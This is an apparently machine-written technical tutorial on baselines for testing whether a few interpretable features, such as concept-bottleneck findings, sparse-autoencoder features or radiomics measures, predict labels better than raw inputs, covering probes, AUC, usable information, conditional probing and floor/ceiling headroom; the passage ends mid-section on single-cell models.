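# Baselines for testing whether a few interpretable features carry signal beyond raw model inputs

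## The comparison and the terms it needs

An interpretable feature is a named, measurable quantity that a person can understand and check, such as the width of the gap in a knee joint or the length of the DNA fragments in a blood sample. Researchers can train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories like sick and healthy, on a handful of such features or on the raw input, the data a model receives before any processing, such as pixels, text or DNA sequences. Comparing the two scores is a common way to judge how useful the features are. But a handful of features can score well for different reasons, and researchers need further comparison predictors, or baselines, to distinguish them.

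*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of model on 36,369 knee X-rays from people at risk of osteoarthritis. The standard model predicts the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a measure of severity that radiologists use, directly from pixels. The other kind first estimates ten findings, including joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification, and then computes the grade from those ten numbers alone. Both output a number, so they are scored by root mean square error, where lower is better. The pixel model had an error of 0.441, and the best ten-finding models had an error of 0.418.

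The ten-finding model was trained with the radiologists' labels for all ten findings, and the pixel model was not. When Koh and colleagues gave a pixel model those labels too, as an extra training task, its error fell to 0.425, which closes most of the gap. The comparison therefore does not show that the ten numbers contain all the X-ray's information about the grade, though for this disease that may be close to true, since radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade. A network computes the ten numbers from the full X-ray, so they cannot contain information about the grade that the X-ray lacks. If a model using them predicts the grade better than a pixel model, the reason must be the training or the form of the data.

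In a less clear-cut case, one would also have to ask whether ten arbitrary numbers from the same image, or the patient's age alone, would have done as well, and whether the result holds at another hospital. Sometimes the interpretable features do worse. In *Knee-xRAI*, Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) graded X-rays from the same archive and got an AUC (a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.80 from 50 measured features, against 0.90 from a network that received both the X-ray and the 50 features. The two classifiers are of different types, so the missing pixels may not explain the whole difference.

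### Activations, probes and foundation models

A neural network turns its raw input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of activations that summarises the whole input is called an embedding. For example, the embedding of a brain scan might be a list of 768 unnamed numbers.

The cheapest way to find out what such a list is good for is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

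*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here the *h*'s are the activations, and a high *s* means "probably sick". Training the probe sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without changing the temperature. High probe accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the label. It doesn't show that the network uses that information, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, because the probe and the network are trained separately.

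Many of the embeddings in current medical work come from foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-MRI model pretrained without manual labels on more than 425,000 scan volumes and derived maps. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans can freeze such a model, compute one embedding per scan and fit a probe to the embeddings. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training the whole network further on the new task.

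"A classifier on the full input" can refer to many different models, and their scores can differ widely. In *RegionFM*, Zhang and Tang (2026) fitted linear probes to whole-scan embeddings for 1,104 people, half of them with Alzheimer's dementia. The probe reached an AUC of 0.721 with one foundation model and 0.925 with another. A set of ten features that scored 0.80 on those people would beat the full-input baseline or fall well below it, depending on which foundation model was used.

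### Where named features come from

Some features are defined by a rule that a person writes down. In the knee work of Irfan and colleagues, a network traces the outline of the joint, and a formula then computes the joint space width as the smallest distance to the shin bone from 16 points along the edge of the thigh bone. This definition is explicit, and a radiologist could check the measurement with a ruler. Radiomics takes the same approach on a larger scale, with standard formulas for the brightness, shape and texture of a region in a scan.

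Hand-defined features can still be numerous. In *Interpretability and Individuality in Knee MRI*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compute 38 numbers for each of eight blocks of the knee, in three views, for both the real scan and an artificial healthy version of it. That makes 1,824 numbers per patient. A network that receives the entire MRI then selects which numbers to use for each patient, so the classifier uses information from the image beyond the named features.

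Other features start with human annotation. People label examples ("bone spur, grade 2") and a network learns to reproduce the labels, as in the ten-finding model. Koh and colleagues distinguish this from traditional feature engineering because nobody has to write a formula for a bone spur. But the number called "bone spurs" is itself a prediction. If it is often wrong, the name is misleading even if the final grade is accurate, so they report the error on the findings separately from the error on the grade.

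With sparse autoencoders the order is reversed, and someone looks for a name only after the number exists. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) collected CT and MRI images that strongly activate a given feature and had a vision-language model describe what they have in common. A second, independent run of the same model picked the right description out of five for 83 of 100 features from one foundation model and 70 of 100 from another. Guessing would give about 20. The features tested were those that scored highest on a measure of coherence, so the average feature in the dictionary may well be harder to name.

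### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, fairly simple network that researchers train on the activations of the first. *BehaviorBox* (2025) has a plain version that fits in two lines. Write **h** for the activation vector:

**f** = ReLU(*W*enc **h** + *b*enc)

**ĥ** = *W*dec **f** + *b*dec

The first line is the encoder. It computes one score for each feature in a dictionary, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The second line is the decoder, which computes an approximation of the original activations from those scores.

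A made-up dictionary of six entries is enough to follow one vector through:

1. The encoder produces the scores −0.4, 2.1, 0.3, −1.0, 1.7 and 0.1.
2. ReLU turns these into 0, 2.1, 0.3, 0, 1.7 and 0.1.
3. Many SAEs add a rule that keeps only the *k* largest. With *k* = 2, what remains is 0, 2.1, 0, 0, 1.7, 0: two active features.
4. The decoder stores one vector per entry, each as long as **h**. It takes 2.1 times the second vector, adds 1.7 times the fifth and a constant, and the total should land near **h**.

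Training adjusts the encoder and decoder on many inputs to make the rebuilt vectors as close as possible to the originals. It does not use labels such as "sick". Because only a few dictionary entries can be used at a time, researchers hope that the entries will come to represent things that recur in the data and that a person can recognise, such as an organ or an imaging plane.

Real dictionaries are much larger. One SAE from Wesp and colleagues takes an embedding of 1,536 numbers and has 8,192 features. Its training rule leaves about 160 of them active for an average image, which is sparse but still more than a handful, and the active features change from image to image. Building a classifier on ten or twenty features therefore still requires choosing them. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) takes the features whose average activation differs most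 between positive and negative examples and fits a linear probe to those alone. As the paper acknowledges, this rule can favor a feature with large values over one with small values that separates the classes better. *GeoSAE* (2026), a study of progression from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease, keeps the 16 features that are active most often, a rule that needs no labels.

### AUC by hand

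A classifier gives each patient a score. The AUC is the probability that a random sick patient scores above a random healthy one.

Suppose three sick patients get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three healthy patients get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient at 0.9 is above all three healthy ones, which makes three correct pairs. The one at 0.6 is above 0.3 and 0.2 but below 0.7, so two. The one at 0.4 also gets two. Seven correct pairs out of nine give an AUC of 0.78. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

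The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six leaves it at 0.78, which makes it convenient for comparing classifiers that work on different scales. For the same reason, a high AUC is no evidence that a score of 0.7 means a 70% risk. With only six patients, changing one score can shift the AUC a lot. Lowering the healthy patient's score from 0.7 to 0.5 raises it to 8/9, or 0.89.

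A score counts only if it is computed on held-out data, meaning cases that were not used in training or in choosing the features. When a dataset has several scans per person, all of a person's scans have to go on the same side of the split, because two scans of the same brain look alike.

Cross-validation divides the data into, say, five parts, trains five times with a different part held out each time, and averages the results. The parts can get too small. *Domain-Adaptive Transfer Learning for HPV Lesion Classification in Whole Slide Images* excludes one of its five parts from the average because that part contained only two positive image patches.

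A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. The accuracy measured on the 63 test scans in *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) has an interval of about ±12 percentage points.

The interval around the difference in performance is the one that matters for a claim that a few features "match" the full input. *Noninvasive inference of presymptomatic abiotic stress in Solanum Lycopersicum* compares five named parameters of a tomato plant's electrical signal with a neural network that uses the raw trace. The AUCs differed by 0.022, with an interval from −0.106 to +0.041. The two methods may be equally good, or one may be better by about 0.1 in AUC, and a few dozen plants per group are too few to tell.

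### Confounders, shortcuts and five baselines

A confounder is a variable linked to both the features and the label that can produce an association between them without the mechanism of interest. Age is a common confounder. As people grow older or heavier, their muscles change and diabetes becomes more common, so the appearance of the chest muscles on a CT scan could predict diabetes even if diabetes had no effect on muscle. *Interpretable hybrid deep learning features of pectoralis on low-dose chest CT* checks for this by comparing its imaging features with age, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.

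A shortcut feature is one the classifier relies on that predicts the label in the available data, but not for the intended reason, and so may fail elsewhere. The models in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) were good at detecting a collapsed lung on X-rays that showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the collapse, but failed on X-rays without one. The models had most likely learned to detect the tube, which doesn't help diagnose patients who haven't been treated yet. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an early note they describe as preliminary, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues report that their classifier for dangerous biology questions treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness.

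A recorded confounder can be added to a baseline as a variable, but a shortcut often isn't recorded in the dataset and may stay hidden until someone looks at the cases without the tube.

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires a baseline, and choosing one takes care. "Random features", for example, can mean 16 features chosen at random from a trained dictionary, as in *GeoSAE*, or features from an SAE with parts frozen at random values, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A weak baseline also makes the features look better than they are. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a study in which the apparent advantage of SAE features shrank once the probe on full activations had a better way of combining the words of a text.

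| Baseline | What the comparison uses | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Simple inputs | Colour and brightness statistics, word counts | Would a crude summary have done as well? |
| Full activations or full input | The whole embedding, or the scan itself | How much do the few features leave out? |
| Random or size-matched features | The same number of features, obtained another way | Do these particular features matter, or would any ten do? |
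| Known clinical variables | Age, sex, body mass index, alone and then with the features added | Do the features add anything to what is already in the patient's file? |
| The same classifier on an external cohort | Patients from another site or study | Does the score hold up elsewhere? |

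## Information present and information usable

Like the ten findings in the knee study, any feature computed from an input cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. This result from information theory is called the data-processing inequality. It rules out one meaning of "the features carry signal beyond the input", but several others remain possible, and each needs its own test.

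### The data-processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and two tosses have two. Write *H*(*Y*) for the uncertainty about a label *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) for the average uncertainty that remains once someone has seen the input *X*. The difference is the mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

If half the patients in a study are sick, *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. A scan that fully determines the diagnosis contains 1 bit of information about it, and a scan of an unrelated body part may contain 0.

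Now let *Z* be a feature computed from *X*. The inequality is:

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

To see why, add up the information that *X* and *Z* together contain about *Y*, in two different orders:

*I*(*X*, *Z*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*Z*; *Y* | *X*)

*I*(*X*, *Z*; *Y*) = *I*(*Z*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*)

The term *I*(*Z*; *Y* | *X*) is what the feature adds for someone who already has the input, and it is zero because that person could compute the feature themselves. The last term, *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), cannot be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Y*) is at least as large as *I*(*Z*; *Y*). This still holds if the computation uses random numbers, as long as they are unrelated to the label.

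Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, also prove a version of the inequality for accuracy with two classes. An ideal classifier, which knows the exact probability of each label given its input, never has a lower error rate on *Z* than on *X*.

Pretraining doesn't remove this limit. A foundation model may have been trained on hundreds of thousands of scans, but once its weights are fixed, its embedding of a new patient's scan is a function of that scan. The embedding can reflect what the model learned about scans in general, but all its information specific to this patient comes from the scan.

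Processing can also preserve all the information in its input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies the data processing inequality to BERT, an early language model. Two different sentences practically never get the same embeddings, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from its embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of an encrypted copy of the sentence, which is useless without the key, so mutual information is a poor guide to whether anyone could use a representation.

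### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who reports "signal beyond the raw input" could mean any of these:

| Claim | Possible for features computed from the input? | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The features contain more information about the label than the input does | No | None needed |
| A limited classifier, such as a linear one, can extract the label more easily from the features | Yes | The same type of classifier on both, with plenty of data |
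| A classifier needs fewer labelled examples when it gets the features | Yes | Both classifiers at several training-set sizes |
| The features improve on a simpler baseline, such as age or word counts | Yes | The baseline alone, then the baseline with the features added |

One result can support several of the last three claims, but one of them can also be true when another is false. For example, a feature that estimates the patient's age from the scan can make a label easy for a linear classifier to predict, yet add nothing to a prediction that already uses the patient's age.

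### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define what it means for information to be easier to extract. They start with the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory, these messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. The messages are nearly useless to anyone else. Decrypting them adds no information in Shannon's sense, but makes the plans far easier to predict.

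The definition replaces the ideal observer with a declared set of predictors *V*, the predictor family. It might be all linear classifiers, or all networks of a certain design. Each predictor *f* takes an input *x* and gives a probability to every possible label. Its log loss on one case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label: 0 bits if it was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave the true label a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter. The uncertainty that remains for the family is the lowest average log loss any member can reach:

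*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*)

("Inf" is the lowest value that can be reached or approached.) The usable information is the amount by which the input lowers this uncertainty:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the best log loss without any input, which most families achieve by predicting how common each label is. If half the patients are sick, this loss is 1 bit. If the best linear classifier on the features has a loss of 0.6 bits, the features have 0.4 bits of usable information for linear classifiers.

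Xu and colleagues require every family to include predictors that ignore the input, so having the input can't worsen the best prediction, and usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, the formula gives the variance of the label multiplied by *R*², the share of that variance explained by linear regression. So researchers who report the *R*² of a linear probe are already measuring usable information, up to a scale factor.

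Processing *X* into a feature *Z* can raise this quantity, making *I*ᵥ(*Z* → *Y*) greater than *I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*). As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the feature only makes existing information easier to use.

### The exclusive-or example

Take two random bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

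| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two bits determine the label, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. But a linear classifier can only use a score of the form *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, and the best setting is *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0. A course exercise, *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, fits these four cases by least squares and gets two zero weights and an output of 0.5 everywhere. Logistic regression, which turns the linear score into a probability, also gives zero weights and a probability of 0.5. Its log loss stays at 1 bit, so the usable information is 0.

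The AUC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. There are four ways to pair a positive case with a negative one. The positive case (1, 0) scores above (0, 0) if *w*₁ is positive, while the positive case (0, 1) scores above (1, 1) if *w*₁ is negative, so the model ranks one of these pairs correctly and the other incorrectly. The same is true of *w*₂ and the other two pairs. Accuracy can exceed 0.5, because a classifier that predicts 1 whenever at least one bit is 1 gets three of the four cases right. "Chance" here therefore refers to log loss and AUC.

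Now compute a single feature, *z* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, which equals the label in all four rows. A linear classifier on *z* has an AUC of 1, and its log loss can be made arbitrarily close to 0. For a linear classifier, *z* therefore has 1 bit of usable information, while the full input has none. The gain comes from the product *x*₁*x*₂, which a linear classifier cannot form itself and which was supplied by whoever defined the feature.

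Othello-GPT is a language model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, and researchers have used linear probes to read the board state from its activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports that the published linear probe for whether a square is black, white or empty has an accuracy of 0.74. When the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe reaches 0.99. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels. But a linear probe can't do this translation because it is an exclusive-or, in which a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "theirs" and White is to move. The lower score is therefore weak evidence about whether the activations contain the colours.

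### Subtracting a baseline in two ways

A declared baseline brings in a further choice. Let *B* be the baseline, say a patient's age, and *F* the features under test. Perf stands for the score of a probe on held-out data. The obvious procedure, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call baselined probing, trains one probe on each and subtracts:

Perf(*F*) − Perf(*B*)

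Their alternative, conditional probing, keeps the baseline in both probes:

Perf([*B*; *F*]) − Perf([*B*; 0])

The square brackets mean the two lists of numbers are joined end to end. The zeros in the second probe's input only fill the space where the features would go. The conditional gain is the difference between the two probes' results.

With negative log loss as the score, the two procedures estimate two different quantities:

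baselined: *I*ᵥ(*F* → *Y*) − *I*ᵥ(*B* → *Y*)

conditional: *I*ᵥ(*F* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *F*)

Suppose the label consists of two independent random bits, so there are four equally likely labels and 2 bits of uncertainty. The baseline is the first bit, and the features are the second.

| Probe receives | Uncertainty left | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 0 bits |
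| Baseline only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Features only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Baseline and features | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Baselined probing gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so it shows no advantage for the features, even though they contain exactly the information the baseline lacks. Conditional probing measures that information as 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

If the features only copied the baseline, baselined probing would again give 0, and this time conditional probing would also give 0. So a tie between two separately trained classifiers can mean that the features are redundant or that they supply everything the baseline lacks. Two studies could report the same pair of AUCs, one for age and one for ten imaging features, even if the features would help a doctor who knows the patient's age in only one of the studies.

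The conditional result exceeds the baselined one by *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *F*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *F*), the usable information the baseline would add to the features. This difference is never negative, and the two methods agree when adding the baseline to the features gives the probe no more usable information.

### What conditional probing found in language models

Hewitt and colleagues built the method to settle a question about how language models process grammar. The first layer of such a model stores one embedding per word, regardless of context, and later layers mix in information from the surrounding words. Earlier work with baselined probes had found less information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in the late layers. Those layers may discard what the context revealed about a word's part of speech, or they may only lose information about which word it is, which is usually enough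 to predict its part of speech.

The team trained linear probes on two models, ELMo and RoBERTa, for five properties: coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, grammatical relations between words, named entities such as people and places, and the sentiment of a sentence. The baseline was always the first, context-free layer. ELMo has two layers above it, with these results in bits:

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
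|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse parts of speech, the drop from layer 1 to layer 2 shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits when the probe also receives the baseline as input, so much of the apparent loss was information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above the first, the part-of-speech information that the first layer lacks also persists into much deeper layers than the baselined scores suggest. For grammatical relations, the differences between layers get smaller. For named entities and sentiment, the baseline does not change the trend.

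These numbers are small enough for estimation error to matter. In theory the conditional result can't be lower than the baselined one, but for sentiment in layer 1 it is 0.17 against 0.18, which can only be estimation error. The remaining gap of 0.01 bits between the layers for fine parts of speech is no bigger, so it may not be real. The fall from 0.18 to 0.13 bits in the gap for grammatical relations is more likely to be real.

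Both models are old and small by current standards, but the method is still in use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses conditional usable information to compare how useful different representations are to a predictor. Garg warns that the conditional gain can fall because the data has become less informative. This roughly halved the gain on new data in one of his experiments, so he also measures the best score the full input allows.

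### Does the answer depend on the classifier?

In the exclusive-or example, the two raw bits have no usable information for linear classifiers and 1 bit for a small network with a hidden layer. Likewise, the conditional gain from adding *x*₂ as a feature to the baseline *x*₁ is 0 for a linear probe and 1 bit for the small network. A linear probe that shows no gain may therefore have missed an interaction between the features and the baseline.

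Pimentel and colleagues argued against restricting the probing classifier. The log loss of any probe is at least as high as the true uncertainty that remains given the representation, so a weak probe makes the representation appear to contain less information than it does. The best available probe gives the closest estimate, and they see no reason to use a weaker one. But taken to its limit, their argument undermines probing itself, because a perfect probe would get the same score from BERT's embeddings as from the original sentence. The score would then describe the language rather than BERT. They accept this and conclude that the field needs a proper definition of ease of extraction.

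Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information was the wrong target. If every sentence had its own serial number, the serial numbers would have the same mutual information with the grammar as BERT's embeddings do, but they would not be as useful. Distinguishing the two requires restricting the predictor to some family of functions, and the choice of family is then an openly stated hypothesis about the form in which the information is stored. Xu and colleagues likewise consider explicit assumptions an advantage of their measure. They add the practical benefit of guaranteed bounds on the error of an estimate from a finite sample, which are tighter for simpler families. For linear predictors, the bound halves when the sample size quadruples.

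The reply is convincing for claims about extraction. If a hospital intends to run logistic regression on ten numbers, linear classifiers are the relevant family, and what a huge network could do with the same numbers is irrelevant. The reply does not support the stronger claim that the raw input lacks the signal. Comparing a linear classifier on features with a linear classifier on pixels also favors the features, because they may already contain products, distances and thresholds that a linear classifier cannot compute from pixels. A simple check is to repeat the comparison with stronger classifiers on the full input. If the features' advantage disappears, they had made the information easier to extract. Garg fits a set of linear and nonlinear predictors for a similar reason.

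### Why features can win on finite data

The definitions so far assume that one can find the best predictor in a family. In practice, training data is limited, and a classifier on the full input has to learn from that data which of the input's thousands of numbers matter.

Turgeman and Tirer work out how much this costs in a simple model. Each case is a list of *d* numbers. The two classes have different averages, and every number has random noise of the same size. The classifier estimates the average of each class from *N* labelled examples and assigns a new case to the nearer one. With unlimited data it becomes the ideal classifier. With *N* examples per class, its error rate is approximately

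*Q*( √*S* / √( (*d*/2*S* + 1)/*N* + *d*/(4*SN*²) + 1 ) )

where *S* measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *t*. The processing step cuts the list from *d* numbers to *k* while keeping the one direction in which the classes differ. The same formula then applies with *k* in place of *d*. For *S* = 2.25 it gives:

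| Labelled examples per class | Error with all 2,000 numbers | Error with 1,000 derived numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The derived numbers contain no new information. They help because each irrelevant number adds error to the estimated averages, and the processing removes half of the irrelevant numbers. In this model, the advantage exists at every finite sample size and shrinks toward zero as the amount of data grows. Turgeman and Tirer also show that the processing step can be learned from unlabelled examples, so an expert doesn't need to design it.

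They then tested it on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with noise added to the images. They compared a standard deep network on the noisy images with a small network on embeddings of 256 numbers. The embeddings gave fewer errors, and their relative advantage first rose with the number of labelled images and then fell, as the theory predicts. But the encoder had already trained on all the unlabelled images and the deep network had not, so part of the advantage comes from that extra training. The knee study has the same complication because it used extra labels for the ten findings.

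A large embedding can also make predictions worse when there are few training examples. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) measure the information that a learner gets from a representation after seeing a given number of examples. Their measure converges to usable information as the number of examples grows without limit, but it can be negative when there are few. They trained probes to label grammatical relations in English. With little data, the probes overfitted to embeddings from BERT and related models, and predicted worse than the label frequencies alone. Simpler, context-free word embeddings improved predictions from early on, but the BERT-type embeddings overtook them with more data. A comparison at a single training-set size could therefore have favoured either kind.

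Usable information differs from ease of extraction because it depends on how well the best linear classifier performs, not on how many examples it takes to find that classifier. A study that claims a classifier learns faster from its ten features needs to compare that classifier with the full-input one at several training-set sizes, training both on the same patients each time.

### Features measured separately

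The data-processing inequality applies to features computed from the input. A blood test taken on the day of a scan is not computed from the scan, so the term *I*(*Z*; *Y* | *X*), which was zero in the proof, can be positive. The blood test may contain information about the disease that no classifier could get from the image.

It is not always obvious whether a feature is derived from the model's input or adds information to it. Joint space width is a derived feature if it is measured on the same X-ray that the network receives. If the network receives a shrunken copy and the radiologist measures the original, the width may contain detail that the copy has lost. Similarly, if a model reads only the first 100 letters of each DNA fragment in a blood sample, its input lacks the full length of any longer fragment, and a classifier on fragment lengths could beat it for that reason alone. If the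 model reads whole fragments, length is a derived feature, because it can be computed by counting the letters.

Features graded by people can also contain information from outside the input. A radiologist who has read the patient's file may let it influence how they grade bone spurs, and one who already knows the diagnosis may let the label influence the grade. When a few features beat a strong classifier that had the full input and plenty of training data, the first thing to check is where the features came from.

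## Score floors from simple inputs and ceilings from the full input

A conditional gain shows how much features improve on a baseline, but not how much improvement was possible. A gain of 0.1 is all of the possible improvement if the full input could add only 0.1, but just a fifth of it if the full input could add 0.5. Garg therefore compares each score with a floor, which is the score from simple inputs, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the full input.

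### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The method starts with three choices. The target *T* is the quantity to predict. The full information *I* is everything the model receives. The restricted information *O* is a simple part or summary of *I*. For a model that receives a scan and the patient's age, *O* could be the age alone.

The scores are values of *R*², the share of variance explained: 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the average every time, and negative for anything worse. The two reference points are

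floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

Var(*T*) is the variance of the target across all cases, and E[Var(*T* | *O*)] is the average variance that remains among cases with the same *O*. The floor is therefore the highest *R*² that any predictor can reach from *O*, and the ceiling is the highest it can reach from *I*. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and *U* is the share of it that a probe recovers:

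*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with an *R*² of 0.6 has a *U* of 0.6 if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, and a *U* of 0.5 if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.7. If the floor is 0.6, *U* is 0, and the score is no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the simple inputs.

A probe can also score below the floor, which makes *U* negative. This happens when the activations have lost information that *O* contains. The activations may still add information that *O* lacks, so Garg also defines a conditional version of *U*, whose probe receives both *O* and the activations. The same formulas apply if a few named features replace the activations.

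### How to estimate the two reference points

With real data, nobody knows the best possible predictor. Garg estimates the floor in three steps:

1. Divide the cases into training, selection and test sets.
2. Train several predictors on *O*: a linear regression, a small neural network, and two versions of gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.
3. Keep the type that does best on the selection set and score it once on the test set.

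The same procedure with *I* gives the ceiling, and with the activations it gives the probe score.

These estimates tend to be too low, because real predictors fall short of the ideal one. A ceiling that is too low inflates *U* by making the headroom look smaller. A floor that is too low also inflates *U*, as long as the probe scores below the ceiling. In two simulations where Garg could calculate the exact values, the estimates were close.

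### A simulation with known answers

One of those simulations is about meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. Each simulated meta-analysis has 32 studies. Their results differ because each study has sampling error, with a reported variance σᵢ², and because the true effect varies between studies, with an unreported variance τ². The best way to combine the studies is to weight each by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), which requires inferring τ² from how widely the results scatter.

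Garg trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to estimate the overall effect from the results and their reported variances. The probe's target was the logarithm of the summed weights:

*T* = log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

The restricted information *O* is the list of reported variances, and the full information *I* adds the results. The headroom is therefore what a predictor can gain by inferring τ².

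The test data came in two kinds, one like the training data and one with a distribution shift, in which sampling error made up much more of the total variance (a median of 71%, up from 31%). The largest model, with 794,000 parameters, had these scores:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
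| Share recovered, *U* | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The lower probe score looks like a sign that the model's activations became less informative. But the ceiling fell too, because noisier studies reveal less about τ². In both cases the activations contained about four-fifths of what anyone could have inferred. (The rise from 0.78 to 0.82 is smaller than the variation between training runs.)

The conditional gain alone would have suggested the opposite. With linear predictors throughout, it fell from 0.58 to 0.31, the halving mentioned earlier, but the headroom fell by about the same proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share recovered stayed at 0.95.

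The 0.95 is also an inflated *U*, because the ceiling estimated with linear predictors on the original data is 0.63, while the exact ceiling is 0.82. Against the exact ceiling, even the better, nonlinear probe recovers only 0.78.

Although *U* stayed stable under the shift, the model's prediction error rose twelvefold, to 2.1 times that of an ideal estimator given τ². On the original data, the model's error was only 3% above that estimator's. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible when τ² is unknown, so the model may well have used the information still in its activations less effectively after the shift.

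### Two ways headroom vanishes

Let *Z* be the hidden variable (τ² in the simulation) and *X* the evidence about *Z* that *I* adds to *O*. Garg proves an upper limit on the headroom for each of two problems.

With weak target sensitivity, the target hardly depends on *Z*. If the sampling errors are huge, for example, the exact value of τ² makes little difference to the weights. The floor then rises toward the ceiling:

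headroom ≤ E[*L*(*O*)² Var(*Z* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

Here *L*(*O*) is the most that the target can change per unit of change in *Z*.

With weak identification, the target may depend strongly on *Z*, but the evidence reveals little about it. The ceiling then falls toward the floor:

headroom ≤ *M*² *I*(*X*; *Z* | *O*) / (2 Var(*T*))

Here *M* is the largest change in the target that a change in *Z* can cause, and the mutual information is computed with natural logarithms. In the meta-analysis data, the floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by 0.36, so most of the loss came from weak identification.

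If the headroom is close to zero, a better probe won't help. The researcher needs data with better evidence about *Z*, or a target that depends more on *Z*.

### Single-cell models

scGPT is a foundation model trained on counts of RNA molecules in individual cells. The count for a gene varies between cells partly for a technical reason, sequencing depth, which is roughly how many molecules the machine reads. It also varies because the gene is more active in some cells than in others. Garg asked whether scGPT's activations reflect this biological variation beyond what depth alone predicts.

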